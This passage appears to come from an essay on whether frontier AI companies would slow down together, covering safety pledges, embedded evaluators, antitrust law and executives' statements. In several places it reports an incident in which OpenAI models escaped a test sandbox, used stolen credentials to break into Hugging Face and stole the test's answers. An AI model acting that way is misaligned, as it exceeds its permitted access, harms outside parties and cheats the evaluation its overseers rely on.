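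In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) turned the idea into a plan. Amodei cited the faster pace of progress and an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. The agents went after targets no one had asked them to attack and tried to break into the system that was grading them. Amodei feared that within 6–12 months a more capable but equally misaligned swarm could take over the internet.

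The plan has three steps:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives a team from an outside organisation, such as METR, ongoing access like that of an employee. The evaluators check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help to assess training as well as finished models.
2. **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress".
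3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, taking seriously the difficulty of verifying compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step regardless of what other companies did, and called on governments to require it of them. The second step needs a joint agreement, and Amodei sought a limited antitrust waiver to allow one. This order makes sense for a stag hunt because evaluators already in place could confirm a slowdown as soon as companies agreed on one, although companies could take the steps in a different order.

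In 2023, Amodei thought slowing down made little sense because nobody would have known what to do with the time. The models were too simple to reveal much about the dangers of advanced ones. By 2026, he believed that an extra year or two of research on current models could greatly reduce the risk of disaster. In the two-developer example, this corresponds to expecting restraint to lower q_c by more, which gives a developer more reason to cooperate.

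OpenAI promised to match a rival's commitment to embedded evaluators. This safety measure concerned transparency and did not require either company to slow down.

In August 2026 the White House and the leading companies agreed on a voluntary framework for government review of frontier models. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that the government was not publishing the framework. A review could reassure the government, but it can't do much to reassure rivals who haven't seen the rules.

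The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September, was public. President Trump signed it with executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of checks that companies should set up when they train and deploy frontier models:

- controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, and prevent it from breaking into other systems
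- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks them again
- an independent committee of the board that receives all the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The accord leaves room for later laws but creates no new legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said companies should police themselves.

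The accord does little to solve a stag hunt, because it does not limit how fast anyone may advance and no company's obligations depend on what the others do. The auditors report to the company's own board, so rivals learn the findings only if the company shares them. No Chinese developer signed. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises the terms as an instruction to press ahead and sound optimistic. Amodei called the accord "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility".

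In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed putting the rules into law. Companies would have to assess risks, undergo tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. The law would also set speed limits to keep AI systems from taking over their own improvement completely, and it would pace progress at the frontier. At least within one country, it would solve the problem that led Anthropic to drop its promise to pause, because every company would have to comply. Amodei adds that Anthropic has taken first steps towards following the framework voluntarily.

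The June essay had mentioned a pause as something Anthropic would expect to join, but by November the company was offering only to go more slowly alongside others. In the second essay, Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. He does make one promise, in brackets, to stop alone: "we would stop" if Anthropic ever came to believe that it was impossible to build AI safely. Nobody outside the company could tell whether that condition had been met.

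### What the companies have carried out

Companies have done most to keep promises that required safeguards or documents. Anthropic has applied its third safety level since May 2025 and has begun to publish risk reports. It didn't have to submit the first report to outside review because its models were not yet highly capable by its own definition, but it was running trials of the review process.

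Amodei wrote in November that embedded evaluators had started work at Anthropic. The promised access, similar to an employee's, goes well beyond what METR had in its earlier work with four companies. But Anthropic could withdraw this access, so it is still better suited to reassurance than to detecting cheating.

Evaluators inside a company also depend on its staff. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press article *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026), OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke rules on handling sensitive information. The three disputed this and accused OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR.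 He said talking to METR was his job. OpenAI said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

Outsiders can't settle who is right, because the evidence is inside the company. Whichever account is true, the dispute matters for verification because employees who aren't sure what they may tell an evaluator will probably say less. The researchers said the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. A commitment to embedded evaluators would be worth more if it included written rules on what staff may disclose and protected those who follow them. Anthropic's policy protects employees who report violations internally and bars agreements that would stop them from raising safety concerns in public.

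The accord's internal checks face a similar problem. Basu writes that on the day the companies signed it, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began to hack outside systems. A company can have the right teams and still ignore them. An outside auditor helps only if it sees the warnings and can tell someone other than the managers who dismissed them.

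### Has any company held back because a rival did?

The table sorts the main promises by what sets them off.

| Promise | Trigger | Who judges | Way out | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy, 2023 | Its model passes a threshold | Anthropic | Revise the policy | Capability-triggered |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | A company's model passes its threshold | Each company | No penalty for a breach | Capability-triggered |
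| OpenAI's framework, 2025 | Its model reaches High or Critical | OpenAI's leadership, subject to its board | A rival has weaker safeguards, or OpenAI revises the framework | Capability-triggered |
| Anthropic's policy, 2026 | A highly capable model, plus a clear lead or evidence that all competitors are careful | Anthropic | The lead ends, the evidence is missing, or Anthropic revises the policy | Partly reciprocal |
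| Anthropic Institute's essay, June 2026 | Others near the frontier verifiably slow down | No agreed verifier | A stated expectation, not a promise | Reciprocal |
| Anthropic's embedded evaluators, September 2026 | None | The evaluators | Withdraw access | Unilateral |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | None | Each company's auditors and board | No penalty for a breach | Made jointly, but not conditional on others |

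There is no public case of a frontier company slowing down because a rival had done so. There has been little opportunity for one, since a company can act on a reciprocal offer only after another company slows down. In its policy of July 2026, Anthropic described the danger that one developer might pause while others moved ahead, and noted that this "has not yet arisen".

However, companies have copied each other's precautions. OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed Anthropic in adopting safety policies, and OpenAI also followed it on evaluators. Amodei attributes much of this to competition for staff. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and those companies then become much more interested in adopting it. This seems a plausible way to spread practices that are a small burden compared with losing good researchers,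 but it is much less likely to persuade a company to give up months of progress.

Anthropic's reciprocal promise also differs from the pledge in the earlier two-company example. That pledge took effect once both companies had signed, so neither had to go first. Anthropic's takes effect when competitors show that they have contained the risk. If OpenAI adopted the same clause, both companies could keep racing without breaking their promises, each waiting for evidence about the other. To stop the race, one of them would have to act before it was sure of the other. A company with a clear lead would risk least by going first, and a clear lead is the only situation in which Anthropic has promised to delay regardless of what its competitors do.

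## May competing companies lawfully agree to slow down?

A direct agreement among AI companies to slow down would carry a serious risk of being illegal under US law, unless a legislature required or permitted it. Antitrust law is especially strict about agreements between rivals to produce less. This is a problem for companies in a stag hunt because the promises that would most reassure a rival are also the easiest to challenge in court.

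### Why a safety motive is a weak defense

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 bans every "contract, combination ... or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Only an agreement can violate it, so a company that decides on its own to slow down does not violate it.

Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", which weighs their benefits to competition against their harms. But a few kinds, including agreements to fix prices, divide up markets or limit output, are illegal per se, meaning that courts condemn them without considering any justification.

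A joint pause is an agreement to stop developing and releasing products. It would be illegal per se if a court classed it as a limit on output, according to *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026), an analysis for Lawfare. A longer paper, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025), notes two situations in which courts may not treat an agreement as illegal per se. The first is when they have little experience with the type of arrangement, which would help AI companies. The second is when a product could not exist unless rivals cooperated, as with sports leagues, whose teams must agree on the rules. This second exception would not help AI companies, since they plainly can build products without agreeing to pause.

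Even under the rule of reason, courts might not accept safety as a justification for an agreement to slow down. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional body defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous engineering. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead infers that courts are unlikely to accept that competition itself is too dangerous for a particular industry.

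AI companies could reply that a catastrophe would mostly harm people who had never bought anything from them, and Felstead thinks a court might view a monitored pause more favorably for that reason. But a company that joined a pause would risk a court disagreeing, and if it lost, it could owe three times the damage it had caused. The Department of Justice, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), state attorneys general and private customers can all sue.

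### Which kinds of pause are riskiest?

Felstead applies the law to the four versions of coordinated pausing that Alaga and Schuett proposed. The middle column summarises his assessment, and the last column compares how much each version would reassure a rival.

| Version | Antitrust risk | Assurance |
|---|---|---|
| Each developer pauses by its own choice, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement | Weak, because nobody has promised to pause |
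| Developers sign a contract with each other | High, because a court could condemn it per se | Strong, if they can verify compliance |
| Each developer signs separately with a shared auditor | Intermediate, because one company's failed test still stops another's work | Strong, if they trust the auditor |
| A law requires the pause | None for complying with it | Strong, if the government enforces it |

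Felstead observes that a pause works better if it includes firm commitments, a duty to notify the other companies, verification and consequences for cheating. But these features also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement exists and what its terms are.

OpenAI's charter shows how easily a unilateral commitment can become an agreement between competitors. The company promises that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI first, it will "stop competing with and start assisting this project". Felstead considers the promise to stop competing a unilateral act. But assisting the rival would presumably require the rival's consent, and the two companies might then have an agreement to restrict output.

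### Routes that may be open

Companies can lawfully slow down in parallel, watching and responding to each other, as long as each decides for itself. Courts have rejected the view that such tacit coordination breaches Section 1 of the Sherman Act. In a stag hunt, this can be enough to bring about a slowdown if companies detect each other's restraint quickly. But one company has to go first, and in Fudenberg and Koh's model that takes more trust than stopping on an agreed date.

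Federal law guarantees rule-of-reason treatment to organisations that develop technical standards. Felstead suggests exploring whether a shared auditor could qualify. A standards body would probably face less legal risk in agreeing on a common test for dangerous capabilities than in agreeing on a date for everyone to stop. This guarantee does not extend to the participating companies, because the statute excludes them from its definition of such an organisation.

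The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge joint research projects under the rule of reason and can limit damages to the actual loss, but it excludes agreements that restrict output. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) proposes that Congress amend the Act to allow temporary, reviewable restrictions tied to specific dangers, such as a newly discovered capability.

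The Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. By July 2026 the agencies were working on an update, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). Felstead would like new guidelines to explain when the rule of reason would apply to a pause. Companies can also describe a specific plan to the Justice Department and ask for a "business review", though an answer often takes months.

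A company that pauses because the law orders it to isn't conspiring with its competitors. Felstead calls such legislation the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term. A voluntary accord with the White House is different because it doesn't require companies to pause.

*Any State Can Make AI Safety Cooperation Legal* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argues that state governments can let AI companies coordinate on safety without breaching federal antitrust law. For such coordination to be protected, courts generally require the state to adopt a clear policy and actively supervise the companies.

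The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller thinks existing legal avenues leave more room for joint safety work than the debate about an antitrust waiver suggests (*4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). His view seems right for sharing test methods or incident reports, but it is less convincing for an agreement on how fast to advance, which is what is needed to resolve a stag hunt.

### The lawsuit of September 2026

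On 18 September 2026, six days after Dario Amodei published his essay on pacing the frontier, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. Each plaintiff pays for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini, and they want to represent all other paying subscribers in the country. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, which would make subscriptions less valuable. They seek triple damages and a court order against the agreement.

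*Buist v. Anthropic PBC* rests almost entirely on public statements. According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), the plaintiffs cite no internal documents or confidential witnesses, and allege an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They treat Amodei's essay as the offer and his rivals' replies as the acceptance. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, later confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

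The plaintiffs also cite a July statement as evidence that a conspiracy was taking shape. In it, senior employees of several leading companies described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development (Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). An economist would read this as describing a company that needs assurance.

They object to companies that "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability". They accept that any company may slow down by itself, and they don't claim that the companies' fears are fake. Their lead attorney, Nick Rowley, said that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between these companies controlled its safety.

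The hardest part of the case will probably be proving an agreement. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, replied to the essay with "Dario is right", which is an opinion, not a promise. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed on the need for pacing but promised only to match Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators. No company publicly named a speed or a date. Lehane's statement looks more useful to the plaintiffs, though weeks of joint safety work don't amount to a deal on pace. To win damages, the plaintiffs would also have to show that subscribers lost something, which is difficult if no joint slowdown has taken place.

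By early December 2026 there were no public reports of a ruling, so the claims appear to be untested. The suit may still affect what companies are willing to say. The plaintiffs do not object to companies asking for an exemption, but they present Amodei's request for a waiver as a sign that the companies knew they were at risk. A cautious lawyer might conclude that it is safer not to ask in public.

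### A waiver, an exemption or neither?

Amodei had written that it would help if the US government mediated talks between AI companies, or at least enabled them. He thought officials wouldn't need to take part but would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman welcomed federal safety rules but saw no need to wait for an exemption or legislation "to begin the work of providing this confidence".

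The two positions are compatible if they concern different steps. A company can admit evaluators and publish their findings without an agreement with its rivals. But Amodei's next step, in which companies agree to limit the pace of progress, looks like a restriction on output.

A waiver from the executive branch might not be enough even for that, and full protection requires a statute. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026) points out that a statement of the federal agencies' views doesn't protect companies from private plaintiffs or state-law claims. Private plaintiffs brought the *Buist* case, so a favorable letter from the Justice Department wouldn't have prevented it.

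The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, a bipartisan bill introduced on 23 July 2026, would give some legal protection to companies that share information or coordinate delays in developing or releasing AI. The delay would have to address one of six listed risks, which include help with biological weapons, a substantial loss of the ability to oversee or disable AI, and AI that improves itself in a way that creates such dangers. Companies would have to notify the Justice Department before a coordinated delay. If sued, they would have to prove that they acted in good faith and only to address the risk. The department could still ask a court to stop them.

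The article comes from an institute that advised the bill's sponsors and supports the bill, and it describes abuse as highly unlikely. The safeguards do look strict, but they also limit how much legal certainty the bill would offer. A slowdown usually saves a company money, so plaintiffs could argue that safety was not the only purpose. The companies might win such a case, but only after years in court.

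Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported another attempt in September.

The argument for an exemption is that legal risk can prevent joint restraint even between companies that trust each other completely. In the earlier example of two companies, a pledge that takes effect only if both sign is worth 10 to each, and racing is worth 5. Suppose signing gives each company a 20% chance of losing a lawsuit over harm worth 10. Triple damages make the expected cost 6, which reduces the value of the pledge to 4, so both companies race. If the law allowed only actual damages, the expected cost would be 2 and the pledge would be worth 8, which is still more than racing.

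Some evidence suggests that companies do hold back for legal reasons. Chris Meserole, who heads the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, testified that because of antitrust concerns, the forum's members had not even discussed how to counter distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a rival's. They all stand to gain from stopping distillation by rivals, so commercial rivalry alone doesn't easily explain why they hadn't discussed it. However, the weeks of work that Lehane described took place without an exemption. The law seems to discourage companies from making binding promises more than it stops them from talking.

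Opponents fear that an antitrust exemption would shelter a cartel. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse". Republican Senator Josh Hawley said "there is no world" in which he would grant such powerful companies an exemption. FTC Chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for more regulation and antitrust exemptions at the same time (Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). The Trump administration described the companies' approach to Congress and regulators as "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep competitors out (Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*).

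In November 2026 the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, put the question to a panel of antitrust experts and published their answers, without names or a count, in *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most opposed a formal exemption but thought agency guidance would be useful. One recalled "a long history of industry collaborations setting anticompetitive standards under color of safety justifications". Another worried that technology would soon make any rules Congress wrote obsolete, and said agencies could amend or withdraw guidance more easily. At least one was open to an exemption.

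The fear of a cartel is reasonable. Companies that slow down together may reduce the risk of disaster, but they also spend less on competing and protect their lead over newcomers, and an outsider can't tell from the agreement alone which of these they care about. However, companies in a stag hunt need little from each other beyond a common trigger and evidence that the others have complied. They have no reason to discuss prices, customers or products already on sale. Felstead, who opposes a general dispensation for AI companies, favors a narrow mechanism with conditions that stop it from becoming a cover for collusion. That seems better than guidance alone, which would leave companies exposed to cases like *Buist*.

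### European law

An American exemption would not make an agreement lawful in Europe. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition, and its list of examples includes limits on "technical development". Companies can defend an agreement by showing that its benefits outweigh the harm, but they have to judge this for themselves. According to Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, the European Commission stopped granting individual exemptions in 2004. It has since written only one informal safe harbor for standards agreed between competitors, which covers sustainability.

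### How the law shapes a pledge

A company that wants to avoid breaking antitrust law has reason to make its promise alone and in public, and to tie it to facts anyone can check. Anthropic's promise to delay a highly capable model while it has a clear lead is one such promise, because it requires no reply from a rival. But it is less reassuring than a contract because the company can withdraw it at any time.

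A reciprocal pledge is harder to keep unilateral. If a company announces that it will slow down when its rivals do, and a rival publicly agrees, the *Buist* plaintiffs would call that an offer and an acceptance. The rival's answer raises the legal risk, but it also starts to give both companies some assurance. Companies therefore have a reason to word their pledges vaguely. Anthropic's statement that it would "expect" to slow down if others verifiably did so is probably legally safer than a firm commitment, though the wording may also reflect a reluctance to be bound.

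Independent evaluators can partly replace direct communication between companies. Constantin reports that Anthropic's evaluators will have the right to publish what they find, so rivals could learn that the company had slowed down without exchanging information with it. Each company could then decide for itself how to respond. Published findings can't set a common starting date, however. To stop on the same day, companies would have to make an agreement and accept the legal risk, or persuade a government to set the date.

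## Do the leading AI companies prefer to slow down together?

The heads of four leading American developers say that AI progress should slow down, but most of what they have said and done fits a prisoner's dilemma as well as a stag hunt. A company is in a stag hunt only if it would hold back if it were sure its rivals would too. Players in both games prefer a joint slowdown to a joint race (R above P), and a joint race to slowing down alone (P above S). Only a stag-hunt player also prefers a joint slowdown to pulling ahead while the others hold back (R above T). Executives seldom discuss that last choice, perhaps because nobody wants to say in public whether they would exploit a rival's restraint.

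### Two conversations at Davos

At the World Economic Forum's meeting in Davos in January 2026, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Demis Hassabis, then head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if all the other big AI companies were willing to pause. "I think so," he said, and described his old dream that scientists would take the final steps to AGI together (*Hassabis on the future of AI*, 2026).

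Chang's question removed the fear that rivals would keep racing, as a test for a stag hunt must. But she didn't ask about the temptation to cheat once the others have stopped, which a person who advocates a pause can still feel.

Hassabis also shared a stage with Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. According to the World Economic Forum's transcript, Hassabis said that a slightly slower pace might be good but "would require some coordination". Amodei said he would prefer Hassabis's timeline of five to ten years to his own of one or two. When the moderator told him he could just slow down, he replied that geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace and an enforceable agreement with them would be very hard to reach. If the United States stopped selling them chips, he said, the competition would be "between me and Demis, which I'm very confident that we can work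 out".

Amodei thought Anthropic and Google could agree to slow down if China were further behind. But Google is an easy partner for Anthropic, because it is a major investor that would damage its own investment by leaving Anthropic behind, and the two already work together on safety. Amodei did not say he could reach such an agreement with OpenAI, Meta or Elon Musk's xAI.

Hassabis went further in July and proposed an American standards body that would receive new models 30 days before launch. Semafor reported that the leading developers could coordinate a slowdown if the body found major risks. Amodei wanted a government agency with the power to block unsafe models. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), the two differed mainly on who should hold the authority.

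### The July statement

On 28 July 2026, employees of several AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support international work on the technical methods and forms of governance "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They said that companies were close to automating AI research, that capabilities might advance beyond anyone's ability to control them, and that competition kept each company and country from slowing down alone.

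The statement had 1,134 signatures on the first day, 267 of them anonymous, according to a copy of the list saved by akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*. The total later reached 1,386. The table gives the first-day counts and some of the most senior people who had signed by the end. The staff shares are approximate and based on LinkedIn headcounts quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*.

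| Employer | Signatures | Share of staff | Senior signatories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 10% | Dario Amodei, chief executive; Jared Kaplan, chief science officer |
| OpenAI | 330 | 3% | Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist; Mark Chen, chief research officer |
| Google | 191 | 2% | Shane Legg, co-founder of DeepMind; Jasjeet Sekhon, its chief strategy officer |
| Meta | 62 | Not available | Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist of Meta AI |

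Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the statement as companies, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Mowshowitz noted that xAI, by then part of SpaceX, was conspicuously missing.

The signatories did not ask any company to slow down at the time. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said that "they don't want a pause" but wanted the option of one later (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). A request for the option is much easier to sign than a request for a pause, since even someone who expects never to use the option can support it. Danny Sawyer of Google thought pacing could do more harm than good, but he signed because he thought a planned attempt would be better than one made in a crisis.

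The signatories' personal comments suggest that they disagree about which game they are in. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that coordination may be necessary. Jeff Klingner, an engineer at Google, wrote that coordination becomes possible once people in China, the United States and the companies see that the others also want to slow down. Both were describing an assurance problem. But Shantanu Jain of OpenAI wrote that, by default, it is in the interest of each company and country to accelerate as hard as it can, even if humanity would be better off otherwise. If accelerating is still in each one's interest when everyone else slows down, the situation is a prisoner's dilemma.

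Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes the situation as a prisoner's dilemma because everyone may be safer if all slow down, while anyone who slows alone risks defeat, but both conditions are also true of a stag hunt.

### Four endorsements in nine hours

On 12 September, Amodei published his essay calling on companies to pace the frontier. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes the responses that day. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" within an hour. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, followed with "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier." That evening, Hassabis wrote that the details needed working through but "the direction is correct".

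Musk's reply was the most surprising, because he had stayed out of the industry's earlier calls for a slowdown, but it was three words long and committed him to nothing. None of the three said what his company would do if the others slowed down. The replies are mainly evidence that these men prefer a joint slowdown to a race.

Amodei's essay gives more detail on how much a company or country would give up by slowing down. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) quotes his view that slowing self-improving AI from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up little strategic advantage and might make it much safer. Anyone who believes that has a reason to keep to a slowdown even when they can trust the others to do the same. But Amodei also wrote that if American companies slowed down by more than their lead over China, Chinese projects would pull ahead. He prefers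 a slowdown short enough to preserve that lead, unless China joins.

### What the Hugging Face breach changed

In July, OpenAI revealed that an internal test of its models' hacking ability had gone wrong. GPT-5.6 Sol, which the company had just released, and a stronger research model had both escaped from a closed environment. Nolan reports that the models found a previously unknown flaw that let them reach the internet, then used stolen credentials to break into the AI company Hugging Face and steal the answers to the test. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack days before OpenAI traced it to its own test.

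Altman said this was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and that it forced OpenAI to pause its own training. He later said the industry might have to pace development to give society time to prepare. Amodei also cited the breach as a reason for changing his mind.

The breach is evidence about the risk of racing alone, which helps determine which of the two games a company is in. In the two-developer example, a company that trusts its rival holds back only if it puts that risk above about 32%. A leader whose estimate rose from 20% to 35% would have moved from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt. No company head has published estimates from before and after the breach, so how far their views moved is unknown.

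A rival could also have drawn the opposite lesson, that OpenAI was careless and a more careful company could race ahead safely. Amodei rejected that reading because similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. He wrote that every frontier company should act as if the breach had been its own. The breach made a stag hunt more likely if his competitors agree, but it may have changed little if they privately blame OpenAI.

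### Why racing doesn't settle the matter

The companies have kept developing new models. Gibson (2026) reported in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* that OpenAI delayed its Astra model in September to strengthen its safeguards. OpenAI then released the model and, in November, a successor (*Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, 2026). On 24 November, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that both companies had internal models far more powerful than their public ones.

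A great deal of money is also at stake. Axios called building AI infrastructure the most expensive infrastructure bet in history, and linked roughly 40% of the stock market to expectations about AI. Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October. OpenAI postponed its own offering, and Altman said the company had too much safety work to do and could do it better while private. That delay is some evidence of sincerity, although a company can have several reasons to postpone a share sale.

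Lobbying is also weak evidence of whether companies prefer to slow down together. Amodei's campaign against selling chips to China would slow down a rival, which a company would welcome whether or not it would slow down in return.

None of this proves that the companies don't want to slow down together. With the payoffs from the first section (P = 5 and S = 1), a company whose rivals are racing gets 5 by racing and 1 by holding back in either game, so it would race whether or not it preferred a joint slowdown. Its calls for a slowdown are just as uninformative, by Aumann's argument about promises. Better evidence would have to come from situations in which the two kinds of company behave differently.

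| What a company does | In a stag hunt | In a prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Races while its rivals race | Expected | Expected |
| Calls for a joint slowdown | Expected | Expected |
| Accepts a deal under which rivals would quickly detect and answer cheating | Expected | Expected, because joint restraint is better than a joint race |
| Matches a stop that its rivals have already made and that it can verify | Expected | Only if the rivals would otherwise restart |
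| Keeps to a slowdown when it could cheat unnoticed | Expected | Not expected |

A company would reveal its preference most clearly by refusing to stop after inspectors had confirmed that its rivals had stopped. With T at 8, it would be giving up a payoff of 10 for one of 8, so it would probably not be a stag-hunt player. The refusal would count only if the offer covered every rival the company feared and the company could accept it lawfully and without exposing its secrets. No company has publicly received such an offer.

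If a company refused even a deal that made cheating pointless, that would suggest it preferred a race to joint restraint. It would then be in neither a stag hunt nor a prisoner's dilemma.

A US export-control order in the summer of 2026 provided at most a weak test of whether one company would slow down if its rival did. The order froze Anthropic's most powerful models, and the company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release. OpenAI then limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to partners the government had vetted, but Axios reports that it did so to avoid a similar freeze, and OpenAI released the model publicly soon afterwards. There is no sign that the order stopped Anthropic's research, so OpenAI had no reason to think that its rival had slowed down.

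David Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down before any government made them. He said that otherwise "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to get rules that protect them from competitors.

The two companies could fear a catastrophe, badly want a general slowdown and still fail his test, because Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and the Chinese developers would still be racing. The test would be fair if these two were the only companies that mattered and the law let them agree.

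### Would a slowdown simply suit the leader?

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), the critic Dave Karpf argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, which is winning the race and preparing to sell shares. Karpf accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine, but thinks it "clearly takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions".

A company that would profit from freezing the current ranking has one more reason to prefer joint restraint. This is consistent with a stag hunt, which depends on what the companies prefer, whatever their motives. But the same freeze makes restraint less attractive to every company behind the leader.

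The two-developer example shows this if the benefits of restraint are unequal. Suppose a joint slowdown carries a 5% risk of catastrophe and gives the leader 60% of the benefits and the follower 40%. If one developer races alone, the risk is 40%, and that developer would get 80% of the benefits if it is the leader or 70% if it is the follower.

| Company | Joint slowdown | Racing alone | Best response to a rival that holds back |
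|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 0.57 | 0.48 | Hold back |
| Follower | 0.38 | 0.42 | Race |

Both companies have the same beliefs about the danger, but only the leader would keep to a slowdown. The follower would need at least 44% of the benefits to do the same. A ceiling on capabilities might give it that share, because companies below the ceiling could keep catching up, whereas a freeze would hold them where they were. Endorsements from companies that are behind are therefore stronger evidence than those from the leader.

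The charge that warnings are marketing is harder to dismiss, because calling a product dangerously powerful also advertises its power. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* reported scepticism about Anthropic's June warning. But marketing is a poor explanation for the anonymous signatures on the July statement. It is also a poor explanation for Altman's remarks about the breach, since few customers want to hear that their supplier's product attacked another company.

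Karpf's criticism of embedded evaluators suggests a better way to test sincerity. He asks who would pay them, and predicts that evaluators who earned a fifth of what Anthropic's employees earn would end up applying for jobs there. He also notes that bank supervisors work inside banks only because governments require it. To convince rivals that it is sincere, a company could accept evaluators it did not choose or pay and could not remove. An exploiter would be much less willing to do this than to publish an essay.

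### Employees, executives and shareholders

A company doesn't have a single preference, and the people who work there, run it and own it may be playing different games.

Employees have given the strongest warnings. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI, and reported that many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

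These fears make a preference for joint restraint more likely, but they don't show how most staff feel. About 96% of the employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had not signed the July statement by the first evening, though many of them may agree with it. Mills's sources were only those willing to talk to a reporter. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had signed, resigned in September and accused the leading companies of gambling with people's lives.

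Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. That could make a slowdown harder to arrange, because the companies could still use their best models for research and rivals would have fewer releases to judge their progress by. Brandon Houghton of OpenAI had warned in a comment on the July statement that rules covering only public models might "slow access without slowing the frontier".

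Executives make the decisions, but they answer to investors, who may weigh a catastrophe differently. An investor who thinks only about money loses the same stake whether the company fails or a catastrophe occurs. In the model from *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, the race becomes a stag hunt for this investor when the risk of catastrophe reaches 50%, and for an executive who considers a catastrophe nine times as bad as losing, when it reaches 10%. If both put the risk at 20%, the executive is in a stag hunt and the investor is in a prisoner's dilemma. Investors would also suffer personally in a catastrophe, but fund managers are rarely instructed to take that into account.

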